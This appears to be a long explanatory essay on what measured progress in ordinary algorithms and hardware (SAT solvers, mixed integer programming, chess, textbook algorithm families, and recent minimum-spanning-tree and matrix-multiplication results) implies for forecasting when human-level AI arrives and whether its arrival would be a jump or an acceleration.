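# What general progress in computer science tells us about when, and how suddenly, human-level AI will arrive

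## Why forecasters of AI study progress in computing generally

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Forecasters ask when it will arrive and how suddenly. They call a forecast of the date a timeline, and a useful timeline gives a range of dates with probabilities rather than a single year. Many writers use other names, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and require a little more or less capability, so two timelines can differ simply because they are about different events.

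Some of the evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and how suddenly, comes from outside AI. For decades computer scientists have looked for better ways to sort lists, factor large numbers, play chess and plan production schedules, and for some of these problems people have measured the progress. Since AI is also software, it may improve at about the same pace as software in general, and in steps of about the same size.

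### Faster machines and better methods

Suppose an office has a million customer records to put in alphabetical order. The obvious method is to search all the records for the one that comes first, set it aside, search the rest for the next one, and repeat until none are left. That takes about 500 billion comparisons, or a little over eight minutes on a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second.

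The office can buy a machine that is twice as fast, and the job then takes about four minutes. This is hardware progress, which means getting more computation per second or per dollar from better machines. Or the office can keep the old machine and switch to merge sort, which splits the pile into small piles, sorts those, and merges them two at a time. Merge sort needs about 20 million comparisons, which the old machine finishes in a fiftieth of a second. This is algorithmic progress, or getting better results from the same amount of computation by improving the method. Both methods belong to the same algorithm family, which is the set of all algorithms that solve the same problem.

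The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more computation the old method would need to match it. Merge sort's gain is 25,000 when sorting a million records. For a thousand records it is about 50, because the old method needs about 500,000 comparisons and merge sort needs about 10,000. Merge sort is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of computation used.

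These terms also apply to AI, where the computation that matters most is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain from a new method as a function f of compute C. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it displaced. The transformer's gain was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one.

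Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. A developer with ten times the training compute of the base year and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. The number is convenient but somewhat crude. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that calculating it requires first choosing a measure of performance to hold fixed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, adds that a single number cannot capture scale-dependence and does not distinguish between achieving existing abilities with less compute and making new ones possible. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a good enough abstraction.

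### Three inferences from the record

If human-level AI requires a certain amount of effective compute, and effective compute grows at a steady rate, then that rate determines when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose the requirement is a thousand times what developers have today. Growth of tenfold a year would close the gap in three years, while doubling every year would take ten. Past progress across computing can help estimate the algorithmic part of that growth rate, and at least one influential forecast used it this way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that in 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of image recognition, with a colleague's summary of progress in six areas of computing as a second reference point.

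The size of the steps in computing progress helps forecasters estimate the chance of a jump, meaning a single advance that would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, measures jumps in years of past progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a chess rating list on which the best program of 2007 gained a bit over five years' worth of progress at once. If jumps of ten years or more are rare across many technologies, the initial estimate of the chance of one in AI should be low, and anyone who expects one needs a reason specific to AI.

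Forecasters also study computing to learn how progress responds to research effort, which affects whether AI progress could accelerate. AI might cause an acceleration by doing AI research. Whether it would depends heavily on the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as efficient yields twice as much research from the same chips. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 70% as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI software, with the stock of hardware fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion. Nobody has yet observed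 one, so estimates of r have to come from periods when people did the research, and some of them use the history of ordinary algorithms.

### Two meanings of "sudden"

People who expect human-level AI to come suddenly may have a jump in mind, before arrival or at the moment of it: AI is well short of human level, and then one advance closes the distance. Or they may mean an acceleration afterwards, as AI speeds up the research that improves it. (The second process could begin somewhat early, with AI that is good at AI research and still poor at other work.)

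A sudden jump in progress is different from an acceleration. If efficiency tripled every year except one, in which it rose 59,000-fold, that year would be a jump equal to ten years of the usual trend, with no acceleration afterward. If efficiency instead rose 3-fold, 4-fold, 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold in successive years, progress would accelerate without a sharp break in any single year. AI Impacts accordingly writes that a feedback loop in AI research would "not strictly be a discontinuity", though a fast enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it.

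Evidence for large jumps in progress is not evidence for acceleration, or vice versa. Four decades of fairly smooth progress in computer chess are evidence against large jumps in software that human researchers write. They are only weak evidence about acceleration, because chess programs never took over the work of writing better chess programs. A high value of r would make acceleration more likely, but would not be a reason to expect a single enormous advance. Jumps can also happen in technologies that don't help to improve themselves. AI Impacts notes, for example, that the first nuclear weapons greatly increased the power of a tonne of explosive.

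A forecaster can therefore change their mind about jumps without changing their view of acceleration. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes this point about the debate on AI safety. It argues that researchers had only become less confident in a discontinuous takeoff, and that some observers mistook this for researchers abandoning their basic assumptions.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish several ideas that people often conflate. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs become its later inputs, which is arguably true of most technologies. A self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities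 go to infinity in finite time. Even an AI that could do all AI research might not produce an acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by applying its abilities, or the computing power they earn, to improving itself.

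Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away. At 1.0006, the Chicago pile doubled its output every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but he wanted to know whether the corresponding number for AI would be above or below one.

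Yudkowsky looked for observations that might bear on the question and found several in computing. Exponentially more computing power gave a fixed chess program only linear gains in rating. Chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware they ran on. The number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling on schedule, a trend known as Moore's Law. Yudkowsky warned against picking a favorite among these trends and treating it as the precedent for AI. He thought they all described different parts of one causal process, and that forecasters should try to model that process.

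Yudkowsky's own example was an exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart extended Moore's Law at the same rate past the point where computers would have a billion times the power of a brain. Yudkowsky objected that chips improve because engineers work on them, so much faster engineers should improve them much faster. This is a serious problem for extrapolating from the past, because past rates of progress depended on human researchers.

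He also doubted that anyone could work out a date, because he thought it depended on too many unknown quantities. He summed up his position as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". He was more hopeful about learning whether early growth would be smooth or "jerky".

In the same year, Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI, collected data on the history of algorithms. According to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, she did so to shed light on Yudkowsky's question. In the introduction to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) asked how fast algorithms improve, whether they do so smoothly or in lumps, whether progress slows or accelerates, and how much of it comes from large insights rather than later tinkering. She also asked how progress depends on how many people work on it and how freely they share information.

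Grace studied the speed of progress more to learn how long an intelligence explosion might last once it had begun than to predict the date of human-level AI. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, the explosion might take about that long. But she warned that these rates might not apply after human-level AI, when there would probably be more researchers, better ones and more money. She thought it more promising to compare problems that had received different amounts of effort, because this might show how progress responds when the effort changes.

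The date of AI's arrival became a central question a little later. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an agenda from early 2015 on hardware, software and AI, called present progress in hardware and software "a natural place to look for evidence" about when advanced AI will arrive. It explained that the split between them matters because forecasters should watch the price of computation if hardware drives AI, but quite different evidence is relevant if software does. The agenda proposed some direct tests, such as asking a modern researcher to solve a 1980s problem on a 1980s computer and comparing the result with what people managed at the time. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) listed Grace's findings under AI timelines, "with low confidence".

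### Why AI's own record may not be enough

AI now has its own record of progress, which is worth using, but it is short. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used six models from 2012 to 2019. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain gains made from 2012 to 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a series for language models that runs from 2019 to 2026. Grace, by contrast, had about four decades of data on chess and two on factoring. Longer series give forecasters more evidence about whether a trend lasts and how often something interrupts it.

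Progress on ordinary computing problems is also easier to measure. It is clear whether a program has factored a number, and a researcher can time an old program and a new one on the same machine. In AI, the abilities being measured change over time. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation a newer network needs to match an old one, but for an ability that no earlier system had, the same comparison may give only an astronomical number with little meaning. Some measured gains are also narrow. *Why I think it's important to work on AI forecasting* notes that a clever way of preparing the pictures in one image collection mostly improves results on that collection.

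However, Grace cautioned that whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer qualities people care about. In the online discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter also thought that her choice of areas depended largely on which data were easiest to get, "so as to start under the streetlight".

Having many cases matters most for estimating how often large jumps happen, because AI's single history is not enough to work that out. Dozens of algorithm families could give at least a rough frequency. They also differ in how many people worked on them and for how long, and we need that variation to estimate the returns to effort.

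Finally, AI researchers may change their methods. Almost all measurements of AI progress since 2012 are of neural networks, and a trend in how efficiently these can be trained would be much less useful if researchers switched to something else. A pattern that held across many unrelated algorithms, through many changes of method, might continue after the switch.

All of this assumes that AI improves in roughly the way other software does, which may not be true. People write a sorting algorithm to do one exact task, whereas a modern AI model acquires broad abilities through training that uses vast amounts of data and computation. The pace and pattern of progress in algorithms like sorting may therefore be a poor guide to progress in AI.

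## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

Forecasters need a measurement of the general rate of algorithmic progress before they can apply it to AI, and the result depends a good deal on the scale used. In chess, for example, the Elo system gives each player a rating, and the gap between two players' ratings corresponds to the stronger player's chance of winning. A player who is 100 points ahead should score a little under two points in every three games.

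Chess programs get stronger when they run faster, because they can look further ahead. Grace quotes an estimate that searching one level deeper (one more move by one side) takes about six times the speed. According to chess programmers' folklore, doubling the speed adds about 60 rating points. Suppose a program doubles in speed every year for ten years. The number of positions it examines per second would grow explosively, by a factor of about a thousand, while its rating would rise by a steady 60 points a year, or 600 in total. The rating gains could even slow over the decade, because extra speed helps less once a program is strong. In experiments from the 1970s, each additional level was worth about 200 points to programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less to stronger ones.

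Grace points out that when progress slows by one measure, it is always accelerating by some other, so a claim that a field is slowing down means little unless it specifies the measure. Percentages often mislead. For example, machine translation seemed to be slowing down in percentage accuracy, but Grace argues that an extra percentage point adds much more to a translator's usefulness at 90% accuracy than at 30%.

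She advises anyone asking whether self-improvement would accelerate to measure progress in the same unit as the inputs. If a laboratory's main input is computation, a doubling of speed can be counted directly as more computation for research, but a gain of 60 rating points can't be until somebody works out how much extra computation would produce the same gain. For forecasting, the natural measure is therefore usually speed, or compute-equivalent gain. Programmers also want programs that are general and easy to maintain, and they sometimes give up speed to get them.

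Yearly improvement can be given as a percentage cut in running time or a percentage gain in speed, and the two are easy to confuse. A program that needs 19% less time does 1/0.81, or 1.23, times as much work in an hour, so it is 23% faster. A program that needs 50% less time is 100% faster. Doubling times avoid the confusion. If speed rises by a fraction g every year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which for 23% is a little over three years.

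### Grace's six areas

The most careful data in Grace's survey concern Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether any combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. At regular competitions, organizers run many solvers on the same problems and machines and publish all the times.

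In the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, Grace found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two contests in a row and that at least one program had solved. For each problem she divided the best later time by the best earlier time, then averaged the ratios. This gives every problem equal weight. The hardest problems would have dominated a sum of the raw times, because the times spanned about six orders of magnitude.

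The average problem took 35% less time after two years, or about 19% less a year. The yearly figure was 13% for 2007–2009 and 36% for 2009–2011. The organizers changed their machines before the 2011 contest, but Grace thought the change was probably too small to explain the difference. (Her summary puts SAT progress at 5–15% a year, which is lower than most of her tables suggest.)

Progress varied widely between individual problems. The ratios were spread almost evenly between zero and one, so some problems became trivial while others hardly changed, and a few took two to ten times as long as before. Solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second, and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. The competitions also include random problems, which are new each time, so nobody can tune a solver to them in advance. Times on these fell by 12% a year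 at the easier end of each problem type and 29% at the harder end.

The averages are probably somewhat low. A problem that one solver happened to solve unusually quickly in the first contest gets too much weight and has little room to improve. The averages also leave out problems that no program could solve in one of the two contests, so they miss every case in which a solver went from failure to success.

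The chess record is much longer. The best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, fairly steadily until a large step in 2008. At 60 points per doubling of speed, that is equivalent to a doubling about every 14 months, but it includes faster machines as well as better programs. Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is a handicap of one extra piece, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. There is no reliable way to convert stones into a multiple of speed, partly because the programs in these records ran on different hardware.

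Factoring means breaking a large number into the primes that multiply to give it. The largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by around 2010, about 5.5 digits a year. However, the computer time used for each record had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, so Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better methods. She wanted to know how large a number a fixed amount of computation could factor in each year, but nobody had recorded that.

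The factoring rate is also a poor guide to the present. Much encryption relies on factoring being hard. In early December 2026, US security agencies and eight large technology companies pressed for a rapid switch to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The agencies' statement concerned recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone has a faster factoring algorithm, but it is a good reason not to extend the rate of 5.5 digits a year beyond 2010.

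The physics figures come from a 2004 report arguing for more spending on large-scale simulation. For simulations of magnetic fusion, the report showed exponential gains from better methods. For a standard model of magnetic materials, it credited theory and algorithms with a ten-million-fold speedup between 1970 and 1995, or a doubling roughly every 13 months, on top of the gains from faster computers. Grace warned that the examples were probably chosen to show progress.

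Mixed integer programming (MIP) is the problem of finding the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Robert Bixby, a developer of MIP software, tested versions of a solver called CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 real-world problems. He seems to have run all the tests at one time on the same hardware, so the results reflect software progress alone. Speed roughly doubled every year, though some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Bixby had started with 2,791 problems and removed duplicates, many problems he considered too easy and a few he considered too hard. Since hard problems tend to gain most, dropping the easy ones probably raised the average speedup.

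Progress in machine learning was measured only by performance scores, not by speed. Programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences improved from about 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, which cut errors by about a third, though the tests were not strictly comparable. In speech transcription, error rates fell linearly while training data grew exponentially.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in 2012 that the best software for most vision and language tasks levelled off well below human ability, and he later told Grace's colleague that returns in language processing were steadily diminishing. But percentage accuracy was a bad basis for predicting later progress. In October 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15% error in an image-recognition contest where everyone else got about 25%.

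### Why the famous figures are so high

The best-known speedup in this literature comes from production planning. The optimization researcher Martin Grötschel described a problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. He attributed a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms and the rest to faster machines. The yearly rates that Grace derived from his talk are consistent with this. Doubling speed every year for nine years and then multiplying it by 2.1 every year for six gives a factor of about 44,000.

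There is no reason to doubt the figure for that one problem, but people repeat it because it is so large. Because of this selection bias, a forecaster who learns about algorithms mainly from striking examples will greatly overestimate the average improvement. Grace wrote that Grötschel's example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

Her SAT data allow a direct comparison between competition results and a table of solving times collected by the researcher João Marques-Silva, who chose his problems to illustrate how fast SAT solvers had improved. One of his problems was not solved within the 3,000-second limit in 1994 but took a hundredth of a second in 1996, a speedup of at least 300,000 times in two years. Solving times for the competition problems, which the organizers chose without knowing how much faster later solvers would be, fell 35% over two years. Even Marques-Silva's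 list included a problem that was not solved within the limit in 1994, 1996, 1998 or 2001.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the dates chosen. For one type of linear programming, Bixby reported a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms up to 2004, then little more before 2011. Measuring up to 2004 therefore gives a much higher yearly rate than measuring up to 2011.

Grace suggested relying less on retrospective surveys and more on competitions and on problems that people singled out before the progress happened. She also thought optimistic samples were useful for showing what the high end looks like. Grötschel's problem, for example, is decent evidence that an algorithm can double in speed every year for 15 years, but very weak evidence about how often that happens.

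Selection bias has affected official claims too. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) that the data behind this claim came from linear solvers, and nobody knew whether those were typical.

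### A census of textbook algorithms

To get a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson drew their problems from textbooks. They examined the courses at 20 leading universities, chose 11 areas of computer science, and took one widely used textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s. Some areas had no textbooks in the early decades, so the total was 57. A problem qualified if one of these books discussed it as important and at least one research paper addressed it directly. This produced 113 algorithm families with about eight algorithms each, traced through more than 1,137 research papers. Nobody picked these families to demonstrate a rate of progress, though textbooks probably favor problems with instructive solutions.

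An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it reduced its family's worst-case asymptotic time complexity, which is how fast the number of steps grows with the input size, n, for the hardest inputs. Going from n² steps to n log n counted, but spreading the same work over more processors or saving memory did not. By this standard, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

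Going from n² to n log n gives a gain of n² divided by n log n, which is n / log n. With logarithms to base 2, log n is about 10 when n is 1,000, so the gain is about 100. The gain is about 50,000 when n is a million and about 33 million when n is a billion.

These gains are twice as large as those for sorting a thousand or a million customer records. The simple sorting method makes about n²/2 comparisons, and asymptotic complexity omits the 1/2, along with every other constant factor.

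Sherry and Thompson then converted each family's total gain into a yearly rate by taking the t-th root of the gain, where t is the number of years, and subtracting one. This rate depends on the problem size, n. If the step from n² to n log n were a family's only progress in 40 years, its rate would be about 12% a year at n = 1,000, 31% at n = 1 million and 54% at n = 1 billion.

Their results follow this pattern. Among the 110 families for which they could calculate rates, the median improved by 6% a year at n = 1,000, 15% at n = 1 million and 28% at n = 1 billion. The share of families that improved faster than computer hardware rose from 18% to 30% to 43% over the same three sizes. A forecaster who quotes any of these figures needs to give the problem size too.

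The table converts these rates and the ones from Grace's survey into doubling times.

| Record | Yearly change | Speed doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| SAT competition problems, 2007–2009 | 13% less time | 5 years |
| SAT competition problems, 2009–2011 | 36% less time | 1.6 years |
| SAT competition problems, both periods | 19% less time | 3.3 years |
| Mixed integer programming, 1991–2007 | about 100% faster | 1 year |
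| Median textbook family, n = 1,000 | 6% faster | 12 years |
| Median textbook family, n = 1 million | 15% faster | 5 years |
| Median textbook family, n = 1 billion | 28% faster | 2.8 years |
| Fastest 14% of textbook families | over 1,000% faster | under 3.5 months |

Just under half of the families barely improved, even on very large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family is therefore only just outside the slow group, and a somewhat different choice of textbooks could have changed the median considerably. The mean would be an even worse summary, because a few families with extremely high rates would determine it.

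Most of the families at the top began with an algorithm that took exponential time, meaning that each additional item of input multiplied the work. A later algorithm brought this down to polynomial time, such as n² or n³. For example, a naive search for the best way to arrange a binary search tree takes exponential time, but in 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that needs about n³ steps, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one that needs n log n.

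For such families, the yearly rate is almost meaningless because it depends so heavily on the size of the problem. If the first method needs 2ⁿ steps and the later one n³, the gain at n = 100 is about 10²⁴, or roughly 200% a year over 50 years. At n = 1,000 the gain is about 10²⁹², which multiplies the speed by about 700,000 every year. Nobody would have run the first method on a thousand items, so the later method made an impossible problem possible. This matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't give a rate that anyone could extrapolate.

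Some algorithm families may show little or no progress because they attracted little attention. Others may have reached the best complexity that is mathematically possible, and so cannot improve further. The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Researchers cut the number of steps from n³ in 1977 to n² and then n log n within two years, and to n in 1982, after which the complexity did not improve. At n = 1 million, the total gain is a factor of a trillion. Averaged over the roughly four decades from 1977 to the study, that is nearly a doubling every year, although nothing changed in most of those years.

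This may partly explain why progress on textbook problems slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the families then known in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. Many algorithms may already have been optimal, but Sherry and Thompson also suggest that the easier discoveries may have run out, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods. Long-run averages therefore probably overstated how fast these families were improving by 2021.

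### What the census leaves out

Sherry and Thompson included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct or best answer to a precisely stated problem. This excludes most of what Grace studied, including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where programs offer no such guarantee. It also excludes approximate methods for otherwise eligible problems, even where they are faster and good enough for most users.

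Focusing on the worst case leaves out more progress. Few inputs are as hard as the worst one, so a program can get much faster on the problems people actually have while its worst case stays the same. SAT and MIP are probably the clearest examples. At the time of the study, every known exact algorithm for them took exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson treat a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. This is sensible, since both would take impractically long on a large input. But under this rule the CPLEX solver, which doubled in speed every year for about 16 years on real planning problems, would have an improvement rate of zero.

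The census therefore understates practical progress in some fields. Ignoring constants could also make it overstate progress. If a new algorithm needs 1,000n steps where the old one needed n², it is faster only when n exceeds 1,000. At n = 1 million, it is a thousand times faster, but the gain is a millionfold if the constant is ignored, as it is in asymptotic analysis.

Sherry and Thompson tested whether this happens often. Only 11% of the papers stated the full number of steps, so Sherry and Thompson tried to reconstruct it from the program outlines in the papers. They could do this for both the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. In these families, including the constants made almost no difference to the gain. For the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants even fell slightly on average.

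That is reassuring about typical textbook algorithms, but the remaining 35% may well be different. Complicated algorithms are likely to have large constants and are also the hardest to count, as the authors acknowledge. In their example, matrix multiplication, a famous 1990 algorithm and its successors have no working implementations, as far as they know, because the constants are too large.

### A landmark with little practical effect

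A result from November 2026 shows how much theory and practice can differ. Suppose a company wants to connect a million towns by cable and knows the cost of each of ten million possible links. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is the minimum spanning tree of the network. Computer scientists have worked on finding such trees since at least 1926 and wanted an algorithm that runs in linear time, meaning that twice as many links would take twice as long.

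By 2000 they had come extremely close. A randomized algorithm from 1995 ran in linear time on average. The best deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, needed time proportional to m α(m, n), where m is the number of links, n is the number of towns and α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. That function grows so fast that its inverse hardly grows at all. It is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, as Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*

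In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) removed this last factor. They wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified and simplified the argument. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the problem a huge one that had been open for decades.

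It is a landmark theoretical result, and a census like Sherry and Thompson's would count it as an improvement. But α is at most 4, so even ignoring all constants, the gain could never be more than about fourfold. The constants matter here too. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) lists how many comparisons between link costs the various methods need in the worst case. The first explicit figure for a deterministic linear-time method was 944 comparisons per link. For the company with a million towns and ten million links, the paper's formulas give about 22 per link for a method from 1956, and about 5.7 for a 2012 version of another old method. On that network, the new kind of algorithm's guarantee was more than 160 times worse than the 2012 method's.

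Zadeh soon brought the figure down from 944 to 5.824, which is still slightly above the 2012 figure for this network. The new bound is better on sparser networks. If there were only two million possible links, the 2012 method could need about 16 comparisons per link, nearly three times the new bound. The bound can't fall much further, because he also proved that on some networks every deterministic method must make more than 1.641 comparisons per link. All of these figures count only comparisons. They leave out the exhaustive searches his method runs between comparisons, which could take a great deal of time on a real computer.

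Other recent results are similar. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about N log N operations on a signal of N points, and nobody had improved on that since the 1960s. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that replaces log N with log N raised to a power of roughly 0.9999999999999, as Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). For a signal of a million points, this saves far less than one operation in a billion. The following month OpenAI lowered the power to one half and proved that it could go essentially no lower. That is a much bigger improvement, but for a million points it reduces the number of operations by a factor of only four or five, ignoring constant factors.

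OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The number of operations needed to multiply two N-by-N matrices can therefore grow roughly as N to the power 2.25, compared with N³ for the method taught in schools. In theory, the gain for large matrices is huge. Whether it is usable in practice depends on the constant factors, which have kept earlier theoretical records in matrix multiplication out of real software.

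Timing programs on real inputs is more useful than counting breakthroughs for predicting what a given amount of computation can do. A forecaster who counted breakthroughs in the autumn of 2026 would conclude that algorithms were improving extraordinarily fast, even though someone timing programs might have noticed very little improvement so far.

### A wide distribution of rates

Ordinary algorithms have no single rate of progress that a forecaster could apply to AI. For large problems that are still seeing progress, most typical doubling times are between one and five years. MIP software is at the fast end, SAT solvers and the median textbook algorithm family on a billion items are near the middle, and the median family on a million items is at the slow end. On small problems, the median doubling time is 12 years. Nearly half of all textbook families have barely improved, while a minority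 have made gains too large for a yearly rate to describe.

The width of this range matters more than its midpoint. Doubling every year gives a tenfold gain in a little over three years. The same gain takes 11 years at the SAT rate, about 16 at 15% a year, and 40 at 6% a year. A forecaster who knew only that AI was software should give substantial weight to all of these rates, some to almost no progress, and a little to a discovery that makes an impossible problem easy.

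## Separating gains from algorithms and gains from hardware

Chess ratings rose for four decades partly because programmers wrote better programs and partly because the programs ran on faster machines. Anyone who uses such a record to forecast AI needs to know how much each contributed. If faster machines account for most of the progress, a forecaster can estimate a date by extending the trend in chip prices. If new ideas account for most of it, hardware could keep getting cheaper for decades while a necessary idea was still missing. The split also affects how much a slowdown in chip progress would delay human-level AI.

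### Estimating the hardware share from past records

Grace took the total improvement in a field and subtracted what faster machines had probably contributed. For example, chess programs gained 50 Elo points each year. If machines doubled in speed every two years and each doubling added 60 points, faster machines contributed 30 of those 50 points and better programs contributed the other 20. Grace's own estimates were very noisy but consistent with hardware producing about half of the progress in chess, Go and physics simulations. Across all the areas she studied, she estimated that the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware.

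We can subtract the gains from hardware only if we know how much a doubling of speed improves performance, and that varies widely. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 experiment, the forum user hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. Cutting its search from 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million, a factor of 16, lowered its rating by about 100 points, while cutting it by the same factor from 68,000 positions to 4,300 lowered its rating by about 900.

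Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used a statistical method instead. They gathered records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power could explain between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the field. In chess it was 88%, far more than Grace's figure of half.

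Part of the difference probably comes from the method. From 1957 to 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew about 38% a year, and each tenfold increase was associated with 242 more rating points. But some of those points probably came from better software in the later programs. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. With their figure, computing power accounts for about three quarters of the yearly gain rather than nine tenths.

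This problem is hard to avoid if each program has run only on machines from its own time. The obvious remedy is to run the old programs on new machines and the new programs on old ones.

### The time leap challenge

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the gains from algorithms and hardware for SAT solvers. They collected old computers from friends and colleagues, and old programs from web archives and other researchers' disks. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 machine, and three from 2016–2019 on a 1999 machine with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems from competitions held around 2010.

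They also tested the old solvers on the old machine and the new ones on the new machine. The table gives the number of problems solved. The "any of the three" rows count the problems that at least one of the three solvers solved.

| Solvers | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old, average | 53 | 80 |
| Old, any of the three | 87 | 124 |
| New, average | 94 | 191 |
| New, any of the three | 124 | 198 |

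The new solvers on the old machine solved slightly more problems on average than the old solvers on the new machine (94 against 80). Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

Individual programs varied widely around the averages. With twenty years of hardware improvements, the 1996 solver Grasp went from solving 73 problems to only 76, while a solver from 2003 went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new machine but solved only 77 problems on the old one, 29 fewer than its 2016 rival. The researchers had no good explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it for modern machines.

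The test probably understates the hardware gain because it excludes solvers that use several processor cores at once. The result might also differ for other problems, and a count of solved problems can't be converted into a speedup factor.

I don't want to overstate the later confirmation.

 

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a replication, but it varied only the software. It tested competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on one type of machine, using problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Newer solvers generally solved more problems on every set. Their gains on the older sets are the more convincing evidence, since developers tune their programs to recent competition problems. All the authors compete in these contests or help run them, and they acknowledge that this gives them an interest in showing progress.

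### Twenty years of planning software

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared programs for MIP and for linear programming, the easier version in which every quantity can be a fraction. Different programs are best at different problems, so for each problem they compared the fastest program from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020, running both on the same modern computer. They measured the speedup from hardware separately by running an old program on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern machine.

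The modern machine was about 20 times faster. Better algorithms added a factor of about 9 in linear programming and 50 in MIP, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000. The 50-fold algorithmic gain in MIP works out at 22% a year, or a doubling every three and a half years. However, the new programs could use up to eight processor cores, and most of the old ones could use only one, so some of the "algorithmic" gain depended on new hardware.

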